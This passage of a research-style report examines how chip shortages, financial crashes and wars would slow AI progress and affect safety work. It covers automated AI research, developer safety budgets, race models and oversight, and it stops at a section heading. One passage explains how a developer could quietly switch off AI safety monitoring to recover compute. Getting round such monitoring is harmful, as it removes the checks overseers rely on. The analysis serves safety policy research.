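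This rough calculation uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that A grew about 3.5-fold a year, although their 95% range runs from 2-fold to 37-fold. They use only the ratio of λ to β, so β has to be assumed. If β is 1, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same amount to A every year. During a two-year freeze, A would then rise 3.5-fold instead of 12-fold, and the horizon would lengthen by 77%, which used to take about six months. AI would therefore end the freeze about 18 months behind the old trend. Values of β between 0.5 and 2 give delays of about 16 to 20 months.

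The steady-state formula doesn't hold when compute shrinks, because losing chips doesn't make already trained models worse or make researchers forget what they have learned. If a developer lost half its research compute, the formula would wrongly predict that the developer's time horizon would eventually fall by nearly half.

More realistically, new models would be no better than the old ones for a while. With half the compute for each training run, A would have to double before a new model could match the best existing one. The developer would also run fewer experiments. With β at 1 and λ at 0.95, A would take about 18 months to double. The developer could shorten this pause by letting each training run last twice as long, or by taking chips away from its customers.

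### Whether chips or researchers are the bottleneck

The main version of the model assumes that only experimental compute limits the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In the three-year example, the delay would be 16 months.

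A company can't hire ten times as many good researchers in a year, but AI might have the same effect. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders estimated in 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code. In the second quarter, developers there produced eight times as much code as before the company had coding agents, though that overstates the gain in useful work. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output.

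METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

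In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it has increased research labour roughly tenfold. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest an increase of about twelvefold.

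Cotra estimates that ten times the labour doubled the pace of progress. This is impressive evidence for automated research, but it also supports the view that compute is a bottleneck, because the pace rose much less than the labour did.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, goes further and argues that AI deserves less than half the credit. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas also has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the rate of progress in algorithms is proportional to:

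labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If labour and experimental compute grow together, labour gets 55% of the credit. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share makes AI responsible for 44% of the acceleration. This assumes Anthropic could add experimental compute about as fast as AI added labour. If chips were too scarce or expensive for that, AI's share would be higher.

The disagreement affects how long a delay would last. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 40% of current progress, or 22% with Tadepalli's correction. The next table assumes that AI's contribution continues unaffected when compute growth halves for three years.

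| View of the bottleneck | Progress that depends on compute growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 100% | 18 months |
| Compute and human staff | 90% | 16 months |
| AI caused 44% of the speed-up | 78% | 14 months |
| AI caused 80% of the speed-up | 60% | 11 months |

Even in the last row, the delay is almost a year. The assumption behind that row is generous, because AI systems that do research also need chips to run.

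### What the latest time horizons add

The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, although growth in compute had not sped up to match. It attributes the change to developers starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others.

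A new training method can change how much developers get from their compute, which a model fitted to 2019–2025 data can't predict. It also makes the dates in the 2025 projection look too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, so an AI model with a 16-hour horizon would need between three and four more doublings to reach it. That would take a little over a year at four months per doubling.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tests could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated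 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The gap between horizons on tests and in ordinary work may be much larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent pace.

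### Existing chips and automated research

If a shock stopped the supply of new chips, developers could first move existing chips from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs while its total compute stayed the same. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training compute could continue to grow fivefold a year for one to two years in this way. But having fewer chips for experiments would slow the search for better algorithms, so some of the delay would appear later.

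Once developers had used up this reserve, progress would depend on research labour by people and AI systems. The version of the model that includes labour gives it about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. The following results come from holding compute constant in that version's long-run formula.

| Yearly growth in research labour | Growth of the time horizon, compared with 2019–2025 |
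|---|---|
| 1.6-fold, as OpenAI's staff grew | 11% |
| 3-fold | 27% |
| 10-fold | 56% |
| About 60-fold | 100% |

The labour has to keep growing at these rates, because a single tenfold increase would produce a burst of progress that fades as the remaining ideas get harder to find. The table understates progress in the first year or two of a freeze, when A would still be rising quickly, but it shows how much automation would have to achieve to replace new chips altogether.

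AI labour is also hard to increase during a chip shortage. If AI systems do nearly all of a developer's research and it loses half its chips, it can run only half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, its algorithms then improve half as fast. If people had done the research and kept their jobs, the rate would have dropped only to 73% of its previous level. Automation therefore protects a developer better against a shortage of staff than against a shortage of hardware. Better algorithms can offset part of the loss, because they let each chip do more research.

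METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly at the time. The finding might not hold for a company that couldn't buy chips.

The quality of automated research is another limit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to rely on their first attempt. During a shortage, a developer would need to choose its few experiments well, and models are still weak at that. They would be more useful for speeding up existing training code, since a computer can check the result.

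Existing chips and automated research could probably keep models improving through a shock of a few years, though much more slowly than in recent years. The steepest slowdown might come a year or two after new chips stopped arriving, when developers had no more compute to shift from other uses.

### Catching up after a shock

Algorithmic improvements found during a chip shortage become more valuable when chips return. The horizon depends on algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by computing power (C), so a more efficient algorithm helps a large training run by the same proportion as a small one. A developer that had spent two years improving its methods could apply all of those improvements to its first large run after the shortage.

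In the earlier example, a two-year freeze left AI 18 months behind because training compute had not grown and algorithms had improved more slowly than usual. How much of that delay AI could make up would depend on how computing power returned.

| What happens after a two-year freeze | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Compute jumps to where it would have been without the freeze | Falls to about 6 months, then shrinks further |
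| Compute grows at its old rate from the frozen level | Rises from 18 months towards 24 |

In the second case, the delay gets longer even though growth has resumed. Researchers have already found the easier improvements, and they have no more chips than before to search for harder ones. The early efficiency gains came from discoveries they would otherwise have made later.

A financial crash could plausibly lead to the first case. If chip factories survived and lenders returned, developers could make much of their postponed purchases in a single year, although new data centres would take longer. A rush of orders might also follow a short blockade of Taiwan. If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, the result would be more like the second case, since large-scale production could take three to five years to resume elsewhere.

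Catch-up could be slower than this arithmetic implies. Some methods work in small experiments but fail in large training runs, and nobody can find out which until large runs are affordable again. Researchers who have left the field may also not come back. But chip designers can keep working while factories are closed, so the first new chips might be better than the last ones made before the shock. If researchers publish their ideas in the meantime, every developer with access to the new chips could use those ideas, including developers that had been far behind.

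### How forecasters treat wars and depressions

Most forecasts of AI progress leave out severe economic and societal shocks. A time-horizon trend reflects only the disruptions that happened during the measurement period. The projection by Whitfill and colleagues covers a planned slowdown, and Epoch AI's 2025 forecast attributed slower compute growth to investor caution and longer construction times. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. Even without a war or depression, this alone would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

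*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. It lists ten conditions for having such AI by 2043, three of which concern severe disruption, and multiplies the probabilities of all ten together.

| Shock | Chance that it does not delay AGI beyond 2043 | Main reason |
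|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and rivals may attack a country that is close to AGI |
| Pandemic | 90% | Engineered diseases become easier to make |
| Depression | 95% | One every 200 years, with a 50% chance of causing enough delay |

The chance of avoiding all three is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% risk that a shock would prevent AGI by 2043. Removing all three shocks would raise their overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 only from 0.4% to about 0.7%, so shocks were not the main reason for their pessimism.

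No such derailment had happened by early December 2026, but three years out of twenty are too few to refute a 40% risk. The Iran war and the autumn fall in AI shares had not visibly slowed frontier development, which is a reason to think that only a severe shock would derail it. But neither event was the shock that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared most, a war over Taiwan.

Under their method, the risk also depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A five-year delay would push AGI past 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived after 2038. If developers are within a few years of AGI, there is less time for a shock to happen first. A 40% risk over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 12% over five years. That is probably too low for the next five years, because the danger of war over Taiwan may be greatest in the late 2020s and because progress towards AGI could itself provoke a war.

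Forecasters who ignored shocks have also underestimated automated research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A forecast that omits wars can be too early, but underestimating automation can make it too late, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

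### Scenarios of a Taiwan war

A few writers have added wars to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The essay *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion that reduces the flow of new chips to American developers by a factor of 12 to 18. In the simulation, the American government immediately gives the leading developer its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. The essay models progress as proportional either to compute or to the square root of compute, in which case four times the compute only doubles the pace.

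In the square-root version, the leading American developer kept its lead unless China stole its best model. If China did, the lead shrank to eight months after an invasion in November 2026 and to three months after one in March. These figures depend on invented companies and a guess about the theft. The simulation's comparison of the two versions is more useful, because it shows that forecasters have to decide how much compute matters before they estimate a war's effects.

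*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) describes a scenario that combines a depression and a war. A trade war leads to a "Second Great Depression" in late 2025, and most AI companies close or run short of money. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory. Replacements will take more than four years to build, so by the end of 2027 developers can make progress only through greater efficiency. Yitz presented this as a semi-plausible alternative to *AI 2027*, not as the most likely future.

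Neither shock had happened by early December 2026. Yitz foresaw growing public hostility to AI, which American voters expressed in November by restricting data centres, but underestimated the technology. In the scenario, the best models in late 2026 could work for about a day before failing and made each researcher three times as productive. The best real models had already exceeded METR's 16-hour limit by May, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain in March.

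The aftermath Yitz described is more credible than the timing. In that scenario, greater efficiency halves the cost of compute in the first year with almost no new chips. The frozen-compute calculation above gives a similar 2.3-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency in the first year. In both cases models continue to improve, but much more slowly than when developers could also buy more chips.

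## Whether safety work survives financial pressure and haste

A slowdown in AI development gives researchers more time to work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, but only if someone keeps funding that work. A developer that is short of money may cut safety research, testing and staff, because customers would take a while to notice. If some developers fail, the survivors may spend more or less on safety than before because they have fewer rivals. The effects of tighter budgets and reduced competition need separate evidence, since a crash could cause both at once.

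The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, found that direct studies of safety spending by AI companies were lacking. The best evidence comes from industries that have to record their accidents.

### Factories, airlines and mines

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each of 7,918 workplaces with itself in other years. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so accidents are less likely to have caused the borrowing.

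Debt and injuries could still share a cause, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that suddenly changed how much cash some companies had, and compared those companies with similar ones. The last column scales each result to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

| Event | Companies it affected | Estimated effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer |
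| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% more |
| Higher oil prices, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer |

The credit-freeze result is the weakest, because injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis. The oil result covers only 19 companies. But the three events affected different companies, so it is unlikely that some hidden factor produced the same pattern each time. Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard for managers to measure.

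Pressure from lenders may have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans, a breach that lets creditors push for lower costs.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points), this predicted 7.4% fewer accidents the next year, for example 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself, so it doesn't just reflect good managers being both profitable and careful. However, it held mainly for smaller carriers. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because those airlines could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

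Other studies have found the reverse. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Filer and Golbe (2003), who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though their sample was small and they did not count injuries. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, his university. Managers close to a financial target may be more tempted to save on maintenance than managers who have no hope of reaching it.

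*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a study of American metal mines, is the best-designed study with a contrary result. It measures the effect of changes in world metal prices, which a single mine can hardly influence. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries per full-time worker and 0.13% more safety violations. When copper is expensive, an hour of safety training costs the mine more in lost production.

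Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. When the prices of those metals rose, the parent companies had more cash to share but these mines had no new reason to hurry, and their injury rates fell. So a shortage of money and a rush to produce can each make a workplace more dangerous, and most economic shocks change both at once.

### How far these results apply to AI

A crash would leave AI developers with less money, but it might also reduce the rush. If customers left, some chips would sit idle, and running safety experiments on them would cost little more than the electricity. A developer that rents its chips would probably try to return them instead, especially if it was losing as much money as OpenAI was in 2026. The mining results suggest that safety would suffer most at a developer that was short of cash and close to releasing a valuable model.

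Companies also have more reason to prevent workplace injuries than AI disasters. Injuries reduce a company's production and raise its insurance premiums, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate predicted a 6.1% fall in its value. An AI failure may mostly harm people who are neither the developer's employees nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a reason to expect developers to invest too little in preventing harm.

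Safety work that also improves the product is likely to survive. A bank will not pay for a model that insults its customers or leaks their data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier developers neglect research on rare catastrophes. A developer under financial pressure would probably keep the tests that customers ask about and drop research that might not matter for years.

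The difference between large and small airlines may also apply to AI developers. Google can pay for safety staff out of advertising profits, while a start-up months from bankruptcy can't. But the large airlines operated under strict federal safety rules, so their record does not show that a rich company stays careful without such rules.

### The cuts of 2022–23

Technology shares fell sharply in 2022 as interest rates rose, and many companies laid off staff. Several cut the teams that checked their AI for bias and other harms.

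Twitter is the clearest case of financial pressure. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 left it with about $13 billion of new debt. A week later it laid off about half of its employees, including nearly everyone on the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Meta had broken up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September, shortly after reporting its first fall in quarterly revenue.

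Microsoft was making large profits when it closed its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time, but that was less than 5% of its workforce. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had hired people for similar work elsewhere. An executive had told the team that senior management was pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, which suggests that haste mattered at least as much as money.

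These cases can't show how often hardship leads to cuts, because a company that keeps its ethics team doesn't make the news. The teams also worked mainly on fairness, privacy and product design, not on loss of control over AI. But like today's safety teams, they did work whose benefits were hard to measure, and they could delay a product that other departments wanted to release.

### What developers spend on safety

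Developers publish little about their safety budgets. The most specific recent figure comes from Anthropic, which released several internal statistics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety work.

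The figure is well below what some researchers have asked for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to keeping superintelligent AI under control over the next four years. OpenAI broke up the team responsible in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received the promised compute. OpenAI was growing fast and raising money easily at the time, so developers can neglect safety research in a boom as well.

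More recent reports about OpenAI are mixed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Also in August, OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training and that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

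In a crisis, a developer could be more tempted to cut monitoring than safety research. If it spent 6% of its research compute on safety, abolishing that work would free only that 6%. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute a job uses, switching it off frees 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%, of the job's total compute. A developer that had just lost a fifth of its chips could make up most of the loss by switching off monitoring, and outsiders might not find out until something went wrong.

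### Safety research outside the companies

Universities and nonprofits also study AI safety, often with money from a few rich donors. This makes them independent of any one developer's budget but very dependent on the donors' fortunes.

AI safety groups that relied on donations learned in November 2022 how quickly that money can disappear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had backed a charitable fund called the FTX Future Fund. It started in February that year and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. When FTX collapsed, the fund's whole staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of its promised grants. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later tried to recover some of the money already paid out, so even groups that had received their grants could not be sure of keeping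 them.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and philanthropy, has argued that a fall in AI shares could cause a milder version of the same problem. Many donors to AI safety got rich from technology companies and still own shares in them. Other shares would probably fall at the same time, so donors who had sold their AI shares would be poorer too. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, of which $8 billion is in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares halve and the rest of the portfolio falls by a fifth, the donor is left with $5.6 billion, and annual giving drops from $500 million to $280 million.

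Todd thinks a crash would probably delay powerful AI, which would partly make up for safety researchers' lost funding by giving them more time. Donors can also give away a larger share of what they have left. But a research group that has to lay off its staff may not be able to rehire them two years later.

A market crash could also make people less willing to listen to safety researchers. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that many people would dismiss warnings about advanced AI as company hype, and that funders and talented young researchers would move on. A crash would be a bad reason to ignore the warnings, because an overvalued company's technology can still be dangerous, but it could reduce donations anyway.

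Donors in 2026 depend even more directly on AI companies. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has long been the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is mostly in Anthropic shares. The OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI in the company's 2025 reorganisation and promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

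If even a small part of this money goes to safety research, the field could grow enormously. But the largest pledges would shrink if Anthropic's or OpenAI's value collapsed, and shareholders who want to diversify cannot all sell at once without pushing the price down. The donors' fortunes do not always rise and fall together. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's successful share sale made its owners richer while most AI shares fell.

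Donors who own AI shares also have a conflict of interest, since they may hesitate to support research that could lead to limits on the companies they own. Government funding avoids this conflict and doesn't fall automatically with the price of Anthropic's shares. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, though some of the fund's partners were AI companies. A government in a depression might still cut such a programme.

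### Haste at the Soviet plutonium works

A wartime AI programme might have plenty of money and still neglect safety because it was in a hurry. The Soviet nuclear programme did so at Mayak, the complex in the southern Urals that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and its chemical plant, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, started in December.

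By January 1949, corrosion and leaks in the metal tubes that held the fuel had forced the reactor to shut down. Workers could have emptied it through the bottom, as its designers intended, but this would have damaged the fuel, and the country had almost no spare uranium. Instead, they pulled about 39,000 radioactive fuel slugs out from above to reuse them. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, helped sort them himself. The reactor was running again in late March.

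According to Soviet figures released four decades later, the reactor's workers received an average dose of about 0.94 sieverts in 1949. That was roughly three times the works' own annual limit and 47 times the maximum average of 0.02 sieverts a year that international guidelines now recommend. At the chemical plant, the average reached about 1.1 sieverts in 1951. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand workers.

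Mayak also had too little storage for its liquid waste. Between 1949 and 1956 it poured about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. The waste contained about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, and about 95% of that entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away. In 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed, and they had to move more than 10,000 others.

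The rush to build the first bomb explains the decision to save the fuel in 1949, but most of the river pollution came after the first bomb test that August, while the Soviet Union was racing to build a stockpile. Secrecy made the damage worse, because the villagers did not know what was in the water and had nobody to complain to. The American plutonium works at Hanford, also built in great haste, had underground tanks ready for its most dangerous waste, although it released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air. So a hurried programme can still take some precautions if its managers plan for them early.

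Mayak's managers could measure the harm to many workers because film badges recorded their radiation doses, but an AI developer that skips a test may never learn what it would have found. However, a catastrophic AI failure would also endanger the people running the programme, whereas officials in Moscow were not exposed to the radioactive waste that Mayak dumped into the Techa River.

### A model of racing developers

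Competition can cause haste even without a war. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders said that the race for AI supremacy might be incompatible with safety. If so, a shock that left fewer competitors might make the remaining ones more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this idea with a simple model.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every team can improve its chance of winning by being less careful. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

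| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and its AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε ÷ n. Each team keeps cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

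s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half in a two-team race and one fifth in a five-team race, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks that matter only if it wins.

What the teams know also matters. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e set at 0.5. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

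| What each team knows | μ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. More information also tends to increase the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

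Frontier developers publish test results and can try each other's models, so they are closest to the case in which every team's capability is known. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a war doubles the enmity to 1, the safety level drops to 0.2.

The model therefore does not imply that a disruption would make AI safer just by removing competitors. When μ is 1 and everyone's capability is known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run the same 67% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A financial crash that left two American companies with a large lead could reduce the danger, but a war that left one American and one Chinese developer, each terrified of losing, might not.

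*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The stakes in a game are much lower than in running a company, but the result is worrying if a shock hits developers unequally, because those that lose chips or money would suddenly be behind.

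### When money and rivalry interact

A newer model can account for both the number of developers and financial pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe would wipe out every developer's stake.

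| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so only the differences between the rows reflect competition. Gan also assumes that an extra developer adds danger only by making the others go faster. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

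Each developer speeds up until

V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

V is how much danger one more month of delay would remove, N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. The symbol κ measures how much arriving early helps a developer win the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A higher right-hand side means a faster race.

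Gan sets the discount rate, r, at 0.25% a month. A developer running out of money would have a much higher rate, because a success that arrives after bankruptcy is worth nothing to its owners. If r rose to about 1.9% a month, or 25% a year, the formula implies that two developers would race as fast as three did before, which would cancel the benefit of losing a competitor. Even a sole developer would run a risk of 12% to 33%, instead of 6%.

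Forcing developers to spend more on safety would reduce risk less than it seems. When Gan raised the safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, three racing developers raised capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less compute to serve customers. The risk fell only from 75% to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the safety audits in the White House's September 2026 agreement with AI companies will not slow the race.

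The model also allows a rough comparison between cuts in safety work and the time gained from a slowdown. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers learn from ordinary use of the models. A developer that gave safety no compute for a year would therefore lose six months' worth of learning. If the same shock delayed more capable models by 18 months, safety research would still have a net gain of about 12 months. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption about learning, and it would be too optimistic if the safety researchers had left permanently.

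If there were fewer developers, they might also find it easier to agree on a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies. The one that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. In the model, the threat of both companies racing in the future can also give them a reason to hold back now. But that threat means little to a company that expects to be bankrupt by then. Such an agreement would also be hard to maintain if either company could hide its progress.

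### A developer without rivals

Competitors also put pressure on each other to be careful, which is the main objection to the idea, implied by race models taken literally, that a single developer would be safest. Customers who dislike a model's failures can switch to another one, and an employee who thinks a company is reckless can join or found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Rivals can also check each other's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 publicly warned about the risks. If only one frontier developer existed, resigning would mean giving up frontier research.

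*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of this objection. Tsoy models a market in which one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take sales from the others, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it can raise its price for a safer system by only part of what the improvement is worth to the agencies.

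Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Race models mostly concern disasters that would ruin every developer, so even a sole developer would have a strong reason to be careful. But it may still misjudge the danger, with no competitor to prove it wrong, and it would consider only its own losses from a catastrophe. Gan's calculation leaves out losses to the public, so even the 6% risk in the one-developer case could be far higher than the public would accept.

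A developer that a government had rescued might be even less careful. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that protected companies may be more inclined to take excessive risks, although it calls the evidence mixed. Managers who expect the state to cover their losses have less to fear from failure, unless the state also sets safety conditions and checks that the company meets them.

A disruption is more likely to leave two or three frontier developers than one, and they could easily be in different countries. Governments might then restrict which models customers could buy. The developers could face little pressure from customers, as a monopoly does, while still racing each other for military or economic advantage.

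## How emergencies change public oversight

If customers could put little pressure on the surviving developers, more would depend on governments, courts and the press. Oversight means the power of people outside a developer's management to inspect, limit or stop what it does. Wars have usually weakened oversight, because officials keep more secrets and want companies to produce quickly. Financial crashes have often strengthened it, because voters who have lost money want someone to control the companies they blame.

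### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

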